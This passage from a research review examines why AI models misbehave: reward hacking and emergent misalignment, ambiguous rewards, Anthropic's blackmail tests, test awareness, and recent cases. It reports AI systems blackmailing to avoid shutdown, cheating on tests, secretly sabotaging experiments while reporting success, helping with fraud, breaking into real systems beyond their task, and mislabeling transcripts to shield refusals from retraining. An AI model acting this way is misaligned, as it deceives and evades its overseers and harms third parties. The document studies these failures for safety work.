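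In Island Navigation, a robustness task with a correct reward, the models with up to 7 billion weights learned to walk into the water. This ends the episode early and so loses fewer points than wandering around without finding the goal. One of the three runs with 14 billion weights found the goal and scored close to the maximum. In the other models, exploration during training had failed to find this better behavior, though an observer might conclude that their objective was wrong.

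Two further experiments would separate the causes more clearly. Researchers could train the same model on the hidden score. If it still took the shortcut, the cause would be a failure to explore. They could also take a model that already avoids the shortcut and train it on the observed reward. If it returned to the shortcut when unsupervised, the reward would be the cause. Çağatan and Zhao report neither experiment.

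### From cheating on tests to broader misalignment

A faulty reward may also affect behavior that it never scored. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained models in coding environments that Anthropic had used to develop its own models. They told the models about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could fail, either in the prompt or through specially written documents in earlier training. Models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when misbehavior learned on a narrow task spreads to unrelated behavior.

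Three mitigations worked: preventing the cheating, adding safety training on varied tasks, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The success of each suggests a different part of the cause.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether a faulty reward is necessary for misalignment by training Llama 3.3 70B with and without the opportunity to cheat. They used 103 coding problems whose tests required wrong answers, so a model could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on a set of ten measures, while models trained in a patched version of the environment did not. Both groups had the same starting model and type of training, which is good evidence that the loopholes caused the change.

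With inoculation prompting, the model still cheats, and the reward still favors cheating. Yet inoculated models in the same study behaved about as well in other settings as models that had never learned to cheat. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation reduced the broader misalignment by 75% to 90% in the original experiments. The faulty reward alone was therefore not enough to produce the broader misalignment, which also depended on the context in which the model learned to cheat. By the definitions used here, the cheating is an objective-level failure, while the broader misalignment is closer to undertraining, because different training prompts largely prevent it under the same reward.

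The safety training results suggest that some misalignment remained because the training covered too narrow a range of tasks. After safety training that consisted mostly of chat, the models behaved well in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some tests where they acted as agents. Safety training on more varied tasks removed more of it.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on 56,000 documents that described cheating as compatible with good behavior. The model's answers then supported this view, even when challenged. But after the model learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its average misalignment score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for the others. Other documents, which linked cheating to a particular style of moral reasoning,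 shaped later behavior as intended. Jose and Stastny suggest that such training can create a new association but does not easily override one from pretraining, such as a link between cheating and bad character. A larger or more specific set of documents might still work.

A successful mitigation may also only hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary conversations and insecure code. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25.0% when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembles the code data. Models trained with inoculation prompts had similar triggers. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, and still gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when the inoculation prompt was present.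 These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they do not show that MacDiarmid and colleagues' models had such triggers.

### Weaker results on other models

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment in 2026 on open models from the Olmo and gpt-oss families. The models often learned to cheat, but they did not consistently become misaligned more broadly. In the more misaligned runs, the average rate of misalignment was only about 4% to 15%, and much of it came from a test in which the model could frame a colleague for wrongdoing. Jose and Stastny note that inoculation prompting brought no measurable benefit in that replication, though a benefit would have been hard to detect with so little misalignment.

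Another group trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, in a wide range of coding environments, using only reinforcement learning and no hints or documents about how to cheat. Both models discovered cheats and used some of them in new environments, but they showed almost no change on tests of broader misalignment. Supervised fine-tuning on bad examples did make both models broadly misaligned, so they were capable of it.

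A faulty reward produces cheating fairly reliably, but whether the cheating spreads depends on some difference between these studies. The models may associate cheating with bad character to different degrees. Varied environments may teach a collection of separate tricks, while a few cheats that always work may teach a more general disposition. Training copies of one model, some on a single repeated cheat and others on many different cheats, and then giving them all the same tests would check this directly. Documents about cheating may matter too, although Jose and Stastny found strong effects with hints alone. The tests may also have missed misalignment that appears only in contexts like the training tasks. Some misaligned behavior has causes other than a faulty reward, which Anthropic rejected as the main cause of blackmail in tests of its models.

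### Rewards that training cannot tell apart

Inoculated and ordinary models can cheat equally often in training and still behave differently elsewhere, so behavior in training does not determine what a model has learned to pursue. Researchers who try to learn a reward from data face the same problem, which they call partial identifiability. Several reward functions can fit even unlimited data equally well.

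Suppose an agent can either ask permission before deleting a file or delete it at once. A supervisor watches every training episode. Two reward functions would explain its behavior:

| | Supervisor present: ask, delete | Supervisor absent: ask, delete |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized deletion is bad | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Getting caught is bad | 1, −1 | 1, 2 |

Asking is the best action in training under both reward functions, so neither a million more supervised episodes nor a larger model would distinguish them. When the supervisor is absent, the best action is to ask under one function and to delete under the other. Measuring error-incoherence would not distinguish them either, because an agent that follows either function behaves consistently.

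ICLR Blogposts' *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* describes a similar case from a video game in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always on the right during training, so collecting it and moving right earned the same reward. When researchers put the coin on the left, the agent went right and missed it. This is called goal misgeneralization, and it can happen even if the reward is correct in every training episode.

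Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state when the ambiguity matters. Let $R^*$ be the true reward, $f(R)$ the data that a reward $R$ would produce, and $g(R)$ the behavior that developers want to derive from it. The data are sufficient if, for every alternative $R'$,

$$f(R')=f(R^*)\;\Rightarrow\;g(R')=g(R^*)$$

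In the deletion example, the condition holds if and only if the supervisor is also always present during use. A change in the environment can make the ambiguity much worse. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for some kinds of data, a reward can match the true one perfectly in training yet take any value during use wherever actions have different consequences than they did in training.

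*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that human comparisons can leave the best action undetermined even in the training environment. Suppose people always prefer a quick success to a slow one, and a slow success to damage. Asking permission always leads to a slow success, while acting at once leads to a quick success or damage with equal probability. Rewards of 3 for a quick success, 2 for a slow one and −10 for damage fit these preferences and make asking permission better, because acting at once averages −3.5. Rewards of 10, 2 and −1 fit them equally well but make acting at once better, with an average of 4.5. Having people compare a certain slow success with an equal chance of quick success or damage would show which action is better.

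To separate the two explanations of the deletion example, a developer needs a situation in which the two predict different actions. The simplest is an episode in which the supervisor seems absent but the developer records the agent's actions. Varying the supervisor's presence and the penalty independently also helps, so that the agent is sometimes penalized for an unauthorized deletion when nobody seems to be watching. Under Skalse and colleagues' framework, combining data from several tasks helps in the same way, because each task can rule out rewards that fit the others.

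The remedy depends on what the training data contained. If the data had no unsupervised episodes, adding some with the correct penalty would improve coverage, and if that fixed the failure, it would count as undertraining. In Absent Supervisor, half of the training episodes were already unsupervised, and the reward favored the shortcut in all of them. More episodes with the same reward would only make the unsafe behavior more reliable.

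## How AI developers have diagnosed failures in their own models

To find out what a reward or a dataset has taught a model, someone has to change the training and compare the results. For most commercial models, only the developer can do this. Anthropic's short post *Teaching Claude why* and the technical report *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), both published in May 2026, describe such an investigation.

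### Two explanations for blackmail

The failure appeared in fictional test scenarios in which a model works alone with access to a company's email. In one, the model's goal is to serve American interests. It learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down, with the approval of the company's leaders, and that Kyle is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero.

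Anthropic considered two explanations for the behavior. Faulty rewards in later training might have accidentally encouraged it, which would mean the objective was wrong. Alternatively, it might have come from pretraining and persisted because safety training failed to suppress it, which would be undertraining. Kutasov and colleagues divided the first explanation further. The rewards for safety training could be at fault, or the problem could have spread from other training, as reward hacking can lead to broad misalignment.

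Anthropic concluded that pretraining and a gap in safety training were largely responsible for the failures in its Claude 4 models. Nearly all of the safety training data consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. The models had learned to act through software, but their safety training hardly covered such situations. This resembles the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described.

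### The evidence for a gap in safety training

In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. Kutasov and colleagues think safety training had tied good behavior to the character of Claude, and that outside that character the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction might. However, the model still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude.

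The researchers also ran a scaled-down version of the later training, focused on safety data, on a smaller model. The rate of misbehavior fell slightly and leveled off early. If the rewards in this training had encouraged blackmail, the rate should have risen. The plateau also suggests that more of the same data would not have solved the problem.

They then tried to change what the model had learned in pretraining. They generated 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that act in accordance with Claude's constitution, the document describing how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. They trained a pretrained model on these stories and then on ordinary chats. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained only on the chats, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. This shows that pretraining-style text influences the behavior, but it doesn't prove that such text caused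 the original failure, because such stories might also counteract a tendency that came from a faulty reward.

Kutasov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a small model. One had only ordinary fine-tuning beforehand, while the other three had first trained on documents about the constitution. The versions that started out better aligned stayed better aligned throughout, and even the ordinary version improved. The researchers take this as evidence against both forms of the faulty-reward explanation.

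Anthropic's experiments are better evidence against the rewards in harmlessness training as the cause of the blackmail than against training on coding or other skills. The reinforcement learning used only environments that target harmlessness, so the experiments can't show whether the tendency came from training on those other skills. To test that, Anthropic could train the same model with and without the environments for those skills and compare the blackmail rates. The experiments also used Sonnet 4 and smaller models, so applying the diagnosis to Opus 4, which had the 96% blackmail rate, requires assuming that it failed for the same reason.

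### Quantity, coverage or the training target

The obvious remedy was to train on scenarios like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to generate tens of thousands of situations in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and kept answers in which the AI declined. The table gives Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior across three tests, which cover blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

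| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the AI declines to misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of these | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

To get answers with more ethical reasoning, the researchers added instructions to the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. The drop from 15% to 3% did not come from more data, because the results were similar when they cut the datasets to 8,000 examples each. It did not come from covering new situations either, because the scenarios were of the same kind.

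The difference was in the reasons the answers gave. If an AI has an opportunity for blackmail and carries on with its work, its answer is consistent with several rules, because the AI may have overlooked the opportunity, judged blackmail too risky, or judged it wrong. An answer that gives the reason rules out some of these. This resembles the ambiguity between rewards that favor the same action in training, except that here the information was missing from the sample answers.

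In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice about it. In a typical example, a security engineer at a power company asks whether to let automated defenses act with less human approval. Claude wrote an answer to each request and then rewrote it to fit the constitution more closely. Without the rewriting step, the rate of misbehavior was 19%, hardly better than with no added data.

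These results rule out a lack of capacity as the cause of most of Sonnet 4's failures on these tests, since the same model nearly stopped misbehaving after a small amount of training. They also complicate Anthropic's explanation, because chat-only data should not have fixed the problem if its main cause was the absence of tool use in the safety data. Adding tools to the harmlessness environments did make the rate of misbehavior fall faster during reinforcement learning, even though the tools were never useful for the task and the users' requests stayed the same. But the effect was small, so the lack of reasons in the data probably mattered more than the lack of tools.

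By the definitions used here, this is undertraining, because better data fixed the failure while the model and Anthropic's goal stayed the same. But one result suggests a problem with the training target. The researchers also tried selecting answers with the preference model that supplied the reward in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, and this worked even less well than the simple filter behind the 15% result. They believe the preference model was bad at identifying proper behavior in these situations. If Anthropic had added such scenarios to its reinforcement learning and scored them with that model, it would have been optimizing a faulty reward. The existing safety training rarely included these situations, so the flaw could go unnoticed.

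Low misbehavior on the test also did not reliably predict good behavior elsewhere. Training on scenarios like the test did not improve results on Anthropic's broader automated assessment, while training on the advice data gave the best overall result. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero by training on such scenarios, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Haiku 4.5, the first model with a perfect score, had also trained on them. Anthropic did not use these scenarios to train any other production model, so later models' perfect scores are better evidence of a general improvement.

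### Documents that help in one study and not in another

Anthropic also trained models on much larger collections of documents about the constitution, mixed with stories. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% in the best case, and was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. In another experiment, adding 12,000 stories about AI characters who showed good "mental health", such as by keeping calm in a difficult conversation, reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

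OpenAI got weaker results from a similar idea. Its March 2026 paper, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, compares three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and later training. One version was midtrained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose an aligned action, another on the same number about AIs that choose a misaligned one, and the third skipped the stage. All three were then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without safety training.

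On multiple-choice questions close to the documents' subject, the three versions scored in the expected order, with the first most aligned and the second least aligned. The effect was weaker on less similar tests. The kind of document made little difference on five of seven chat tests. On a test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs did better than the one trained on documents about aligned AIs. Average scores did not differ significantly on tests where the models acted as agents.

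Blackmail was an exception because the documents about aligned AIs helped more than those about misaligned AIs, as Anthropic's results would suggest. But models given either kind did better than the model given neither. OpenAI suggests that documents about alignment may make the subject more prominent to a model, however the AIs in them behave. It did not check whether the documents also made the models better at recognizing when they were being tested.

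The two studies used similar amounts of text, about 340 million tokens in OpenAI's case, so the amount is unlikely to explain the difference in results. They used different kinds of documents and different training afterward. In Anthropic's experiment, the gains survived reinforcement learning that was itself meant to make the model harmless. OpenAI's models were then trained on unrelated skills, which is a harder test of whether the gains last. Testing each set of documents with each kind of later training would show which difference mattered.

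### Recognition of the test

A model might also have a zero rate because it recognizes the test and so behaves well. As one precaution, Kutasov and colleagues used models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data could not have included it. This doesn't protect results from later models, and a model may notice that a scenario is contrived even if it has never seen it before.

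*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions a more direct test, in which researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested and its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. The 0% rate therefore seems to have depended partly on the model recognizing the test, unless the suppression disturbed something else. Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like the test, which may have taught it to recognize them, so the figure could differ for later models.

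Newer models very often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one of its pre-release tests, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

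A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic therefore used interpretability tools to look for cases in which awareness of a test influenced a model's choice. It found signs of this influence in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behavior changed, or in which direction.

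A model may also behave worse when it thinks it is in a simulation, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

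Later Claude models behaved better, but Anthropic and the UK institute disagree on whether the reason is improved training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### An investigation that found no single cause

Anthropic had less success explaining some related incidents. In September 2026, it published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The break-ins could have been due to a task limit, since the models had false information about their situation.

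The researchers tested this by rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts with altered evidence. When they added clues that an attack was unauthorized, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, so missing information explains part of its failure. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

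Anthropic then searched for the source of this biased reasoning in its training, going back to the Claude 4 models. It found examples in reinforcement learning transcripts, but they did not become more common as training went on, which is evidence against a reward that directly encouraged them. Adding more alignment environments reduced the behavior on a separate test. That suggests undertraining, but Anthropic says it found no definitive root cause.

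The company also withdrew part of an earlier diagnosis. In July it said the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now says it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Its pre-release tests also missed the problem, because none set a task with no permitted solution in an environment with mixed signs of being real or simulated.

### New failures in the summer of 2026

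Lynch and colleagues looked for further failures by writing simulated workplaces and having an AI auditor play the other characters. They found four.

| Failure | Clearest example | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment, secretly replaced its data with zeros and reported success | 11 of 20 runs; one covert case in 220 runs of eleven other models |
| Help with fraud | GPT-5.5 removed a founder's suspicious payment from a company file | 13 of 20 runs; other models ranged from 0 to 20 |
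| False labels | Claude models misgraded transcripts to protect behavior they approved of | Up to 85.6% of answers, for Claude Mythos Preview |
| Coaching a whistleblower | Claude Opus 4.5 helped an employee reveal confidential test results | No reliable measure; models leaked information themselves in at most 3 of 20 runs |

These rates are a poor basis for comparing models. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and tailored the scenarios to particular models, so a model's low rate may mean only that they didn't find a scenario in which it fails. Gemini 3.1 Pro also suspected it was being tested in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, more than any other model, and was slightly more likely to act covertly in those runs.

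In other runs of the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 recognized that the founder's figure would mislead investors and refused to send it. In others, it went too far the other way and warned the investors from the founder's own laptop. The model could detect the fraud, so a simple lack of capacity does not explain why it sometimes helped.

In a more controlled experiment on the false labels, Claude models had to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The other AI had refused, on ethical grounds, to do things such as help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was "noncompliant". When told that developers would use transcripts with this label to train the refusals away, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When told instead that developers would train against transcripts labeled "compliant", it gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time. The transcripts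 and the correct label were the same in both cases, so the expected consequence must have influenced the answers.

Part of the failure came from an ambiguous task. Some models argued that an AI that refuses a harmful order is complying with its developer's principles. A stricter definition ruled out this reading and lowered Mythos Preview's rate of false labels to 6.7%, although the model then mostly declined to give a label, which Anthropic's constitution permits. Even with an explicit option to abstain, Opus 4.8 gave false labels in 16.7% of cases under the original definition.

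Training that teaches ethical reasons could conceivably contribute to this problem, if a model applies those reasons against the person it works for. Models from other companies gave far fewer false labels, but Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. A fairer test would compare one model's performance on the same grading task before and after such training.

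### Fixes without a diagnosis

A developer can also search for a remedy without first explaining the failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner let AI agents do this for ten failures, including sycophancy, jailbreaks, reward hacking and privacy violations. As in the sycophancy experiments, they measured the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed. For each failure, the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed half of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero.

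For all ten failures, the best-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize, much as with Sonnet 4.5 and the blackmail scenarios. The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the seven failures those researchers addressed. However, the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

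Half an hour of training made these models safer, so limited capacity cannot fully explain any of the ten failures. The results don't show whether the data or the objective was at fault, because the agents could change both at once. The remaining gap doesn't measure the models' limits either, because the training runs were short and a perfect score may be impossible on a benchmark with errors in its labels.

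### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can test a released model and confirm that it no longer resorts to blackmail. Lynch and colleagues also published their transcripts, and Anthropic released the one from the Mythos 5 incident. But this evidence mostly concerns how the models behave. Anthropic has not published the safety data for Claude 4, so the claim that they contained almost no tool use rests on the company's own account. Outsiders also cannot repeat the experiments on the pretrained version of Sonnet 4 or find out how many other explanations the researchers tested but did not report. Anthropic has an interest in a diagnosis that points to a problem it has already fixed, although it also published the search that found no cause.

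Other researchers could try the same kinds of data on open models, but any difference in results would be hard to explain. Kutasov and colleagues warn that undocumented details of Anthropic's training may matter. Researchers would learn more from the developer's records. For the four break-ins during security exercises, Anthropic agreed to give the evaluation organization METR wide-ranging access to transcripts and to let Anthropic employees share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks.

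Without such access, outsiders may know only the symptoms. For example, a developer might cancel a model's release and disclose only that the model deceived users too often and went beyond its authorized tasks. Either rewards that favored finishing a task by any means or safety data with too few long tasks could produce this behavior. To tell these causes apart, outsiders would need to know how the behavior changed when the developer varied the rewards and the data separately.
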